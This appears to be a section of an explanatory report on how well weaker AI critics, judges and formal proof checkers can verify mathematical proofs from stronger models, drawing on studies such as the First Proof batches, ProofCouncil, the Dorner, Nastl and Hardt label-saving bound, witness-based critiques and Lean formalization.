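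## What this implies for judging work beyond the critic's ability

Suppose a generator solves 80 of 100 problems, and a weaker critic can solve 50 of those 80 and none of the other 20. If the critic re-solves each problem and compares answers, it accepts 50 of the correct solutions and rejects the other 30. With a shared-error rate of 0.4, it also accepts 8 of the 20 wrong solutions, because it reaches the same wrong answers as the generator.

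Of the solutions the critic accepts, 86% are correct, compared with 80% of the full set. But on the 50 problems the critic can't solve, it accepts eight solutions, and all eight are wrong. Pure re-solving therefore doesn't help the critic judge work beyond its ability.

A critic that checks steps could do much better than one that re-solves the problem, because it judges one step at a time. A proof that took a brilliant idea to find may consist entirely of steps that a much weaker reader can follow. Step checking fails when a crucial step is too hard for the critic, or when the flaw isn't in any written step.

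### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, critics detected far fewer errors as generators improved. Qwen2.5-72B's detection rate fell from 68% on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to 17% on those of Qwen3-32B, a better solver than the critic. Nearly all of the 15 critics showed a similar decline in all three subjects. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on the same problems, so the decline can't come from strong generators failing only on harder ones.

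Mistakes in the answer keys may exaggerate the decline a little. If a key is wrong, a strong generator that finds the true answer counts as wrong, and a critic that accepts its solution counts as having missed an error.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that strong generators' mistakes fit the rest of the solution. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini look for three kinds of surface error in the generators' wrong solutions: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary facts, and a missing final answer. These errors became rarer as generators improved. The mistakes that remained in strong generators' solutions included missed cases.

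Omitted cases also make step checking harder. A critic can spot a wrong sum or a contradiction by reading the lines involved, but to notice an omitted case, it has to work out which cases exist, which is part of solving the problem. It can avoid that work only by requiring the solution to prove that its list of cases is complete.

The critics accepted almost all of the correct solutions from the strongest generators, whereas a critic that only re-solved the problem would reject those it couldn't reproduce. However, Zhou and colleagues measured acceptance only on problems that every generator had solved at least once, so the critics could probably have solved most of them. Even so, a critic that passes 83% of a stronger model's wrong solutions seems to accept any coherent argument.

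The reasoning critics Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, run in thinking mode, also rejected fewer wrong solutions as generators improved, although the decline appears to have been milder.

Using a better ordinary critic didn't help much. Filtering strong generators' solutions with GPT-4o raised the share of correct ones by at most about 10 percentage points, little more than filtering with the small Qwen2.5-7B did. Filtering helped weaker generators much more. On fairly easy problems, it cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

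Kong and colleagues found a related pattern when they had 2026 models write proofs for 31 problems and judge existing proofs of the same problems. The models that wrote the best proofs also tended to reject the most invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This suggests that finding flaws in a proof takes some of the same ability as writing one. But the correlation between proof writing and overall accuracy as a critic was only 0.21. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, for example, wrote good proofs but rejected many valid ones, so the 0.78 correlation may partly reflect strictness.

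### How much human labeling a weaker judge can save

Developers also use models as judges to estimate how often a new model is right. A judge that is weaker than the models it compares can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. One model gets the same 70 right and 10 more, and a better model gets those 80 right and another 10. The judge's answers match the first model's on 90 questions but the better model's on only 80.

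Human labels can correct this bias. People grade a small sample of answers that the judge has also graded, and the developers use the differences to adjust the judge's verdicts on a much larger sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many human labels this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then for an equally precise estimate:

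labels needed with the judge ≥ (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

Their main theorem limits ρ. Let b be the share of the new model's answers that are correct, and a the share that the judge grades correctly. If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5. A judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it judges. The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the sample is random, and that the correction leaves no bias on average.

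The saving in human labels is often much smaller than half. If a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and rejects 45% of its wrong ones, the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. But ρ² is only about 0.18, so the number of human labels needed falls from 1,000 to about 820. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but would save no labels.

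The re-solver at the start of this section correctly judges 62% of the solutions, compared with the generator's 80%, so the theorem applies to it. Its verdicts would save only about 3% of the labels. The hypothetical step checker that accepted 83% of correct solutions and detected 66% of flawed ones would save about 20% with the same generator.

Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit may not hold when judging is much easier than the task. Good step checking would create that situation. A critic that accepted 95% of this generator's correct solutions and detected 90% of the flawed ones would be right more often than the generator, and could reduce the number of labels needed by about two-thirds. In tests with 2024 models on academic questions and chatbot conversations, reductions of more than half were rare and occurred when the judge was stronger than the model it evaluated.

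The theorem concerns estimates of a model's average accuracy. It doesn't prevent a weaker critic from finding the error in a particular proof.

### A gap that the critic underrated

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Even experts can struggle to judge the results. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organizers found some solutions from the first batch nearly impossible to vet.

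For the second batch, in June 2026, about 30 expert referees graded 39 solutions from four systems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that the solutions tended to cover routine parts in great detail and the hardest steps only briefly. Some stated that a key result followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain it. Such solutions are hard for a step checker to judge, because it can confirm dozens of easy steps and then reach one that would take research to check.

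The most successful system in that batch was ProofCouncil (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026). One copy of GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof and another criticizes it, so the critic is as strong as the generator. The critic remembers earlier drafts, but the system replaces it with a fresh one every three rounds. The system accepts a proof only if a critic that hasn't seen the earlier drafts approves it. ProofCouncil solved six of the ten problems, allowing for minor revisions. GPT-5.5-Pro solved five when answering once, at about $12 a problem compared with $350 for ProofCouncil. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one of those five because of a technical fault.

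ProofCouncil's critic wrongly accepted a proof about matroids, structures that generalize the idea of linear independence. The proof relied on a technical fact and cited two sources for it, but one covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the fact is probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions, and the final decision was to reject it.

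Schmitt and colleagues then gave the proof to GPT-5.5-Pro again, in stages. With only the proof, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions. After seeing the human solution, it recognized that the missing part was substantial and recommended major revisions instead. After also reading the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the central claim had no proof and that the cited papers didn't support it.

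So the model could find roughly the right place by reading the proof, but it didn't identify how much was missing until it had a solution. Judging the size of a gap means estimating what it would take to fill it, which is close to solving that part of the problem. This is a single case, though, and the human solution may have influenced the model simply by containing a long argument where the submission had a sentence. The model could also have caught the false citations by reading the cited papers, without solving anything.

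The critic also made other kinds of mistakes. On one problem it rejected every draft, although the referees judged the submitted proof correct apart from minor revisions. On another, a critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted seven incomplete versions, but fresh critics rejected all seven. Following the author's reasoning over many rounds may have made the critic easier to persuade.

A critic and an author can also misread a problem in the same way. Schmitt and colleagues collected 30 open problems from researchers and received expert reviews of 21 of the results. In two cases, ProofCouncil had correctly solved an easier problem than the one the researcher meant. A critic with the same misunderstanding could check every step without noticing the mistake.

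ProofCouncil has since improved. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that it solved nine of ten problems in First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, and that GPT-6 Astra solved seven. In that batch, a submission could score below zero and not submitting scored zero, so the scoring favored systems that checked their work first. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against combining the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

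### Repeated passes over the same proof

The pipeline in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* also uses one model as both solver and verifier. The verification prompt tells the verifier not to solve the problem, correct errors or fill gaps. If the verifier finds a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts, such as other cases. If it finds only a gap in the justification, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks.

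The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. When the same models chose the best of their own 32 attempts, they scored between 21% and 38%. The verifier probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the pipeline also gave the solver much more time to revise its work. The developers judged the verifier favorably from experience and didn't measure its error rates.

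Repeated checks help only if they miss different errors, which seems to hold for olympiad solutions but much less for research proofs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, eight passes by GPT-5.4 mini over the olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify together caught about 90% of the wrong steps. The stronger GPT-5.5 then checked 16 research proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had identified 24 errors. One pass over each whole proof caught 54% of the errors, and further passes added almost nothing, evidently because the critic kept missing the same ones.

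Dividing the proofs into smaller parts worked better. A model first rewrote each proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checked the modules separately. One pass caught 66% of the errors without a higher share of false alarms, and repeated passes raised this to 71%. The gain from 54% to 66% is uncertain because it amounts to only about three errors. The method also depends on a faithful rewrite, and a module that contains the hardest step of a proof is still hard to check.

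### Critiques that carry their own evidence

A critic can also give evidence that lets someone less capable confirm the error. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such evidence a witness. It proves that a solution contains an error, and a reader can check it against a short excerpt. For example, θ = 30° is a witness against the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The reader can confirm it with a calculator, without solving the problem or knowing how the critic found it.

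A valid witness proves that the solution is wrong. If no critic produces one, the solution may be right, or the critics may not have been good enough to find the error. Someone still has to judge how strongly a particular set of critics' failure to find an error supports the solution.

Marro and colleagues tested the idea with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The models wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered one another's, and criticized the answers. When a model disputed a critique, it and the critic could debate for up to five turns each. A panel of other models then ruled on the claim, and people decided it if the panel's members disagreed.

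The researchers then replaced the human adjudicators with each model in turn. The rankings of the eight models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98 with the original rankings, even when GPT-3.5, the weakest solver, made the decisions. This is encouraging because GPT-3.5 was deciding disputes about work far beyond its ability, but rankings of models with such different abilities can stay the same despite many individual mistakes. GPT-3.5 could also read the debates, in which stronger models explained the alleged errors, and the human adjudicators had been allowed to use language models themselves.

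A counterexample would not have exposed the gap in ProofCouncil's matroid proof, because the unproved fact is probably true. But Marro and colleagues' system also lets a critic object that a solution is missing something the reader needs in order to check it. The author then has to supply the argument. The adjudicator still has to decide whether the gap is routine or serious, and GPT-5.5-Pro got that judgment wrong.

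### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof checkers remove the need to judge gaps. In a language such as Lean, a proof has to justify every inference, and a program tests each one against fixed rules. An appeal to "standard arguments" fails unless the file contains those arguments or builds on results already proved in Lean. The program only checks steps and never solves the problem, so it works equally well however much stronger the author is than the reader.

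Someone first has to write the proof in the formal language. For research mathematics this has taken experts months or years, but models can now do much of the work. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a Lean version of the main parts of one of ProofCouncil's proofs. The problem, posed by Paul Erdős, is to find how few different numerators the fractions a/b can have in lowest terms when a and b come from a set of n positive integers.

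ProofCouncil showed that the smallest possible number grows roughly like the square root of n, whereas the best published upper bound had been n^(2/3). The Lean version proves this rate of growth. It doesn't cover the more precise upper bound that ProofCouncil's proof also gives, so a reader has to know which claims Lean has checked.

Schmitt and colleagues also confirmed by hand that the formal statements had their intended meaning. Lean can't do this because it has only the formal statement, not the original question. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes the same point about ten results that OpenAI obtained with its Astra model. A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and decide whether the result matters.

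This could go wrong with problems like the two that ProofCouncil misread. If the system had also translated its own reading into Lean, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the easier problem. Comparing the Lean statement with the original question usually takes much less work than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who knows what the question was intended to mean.
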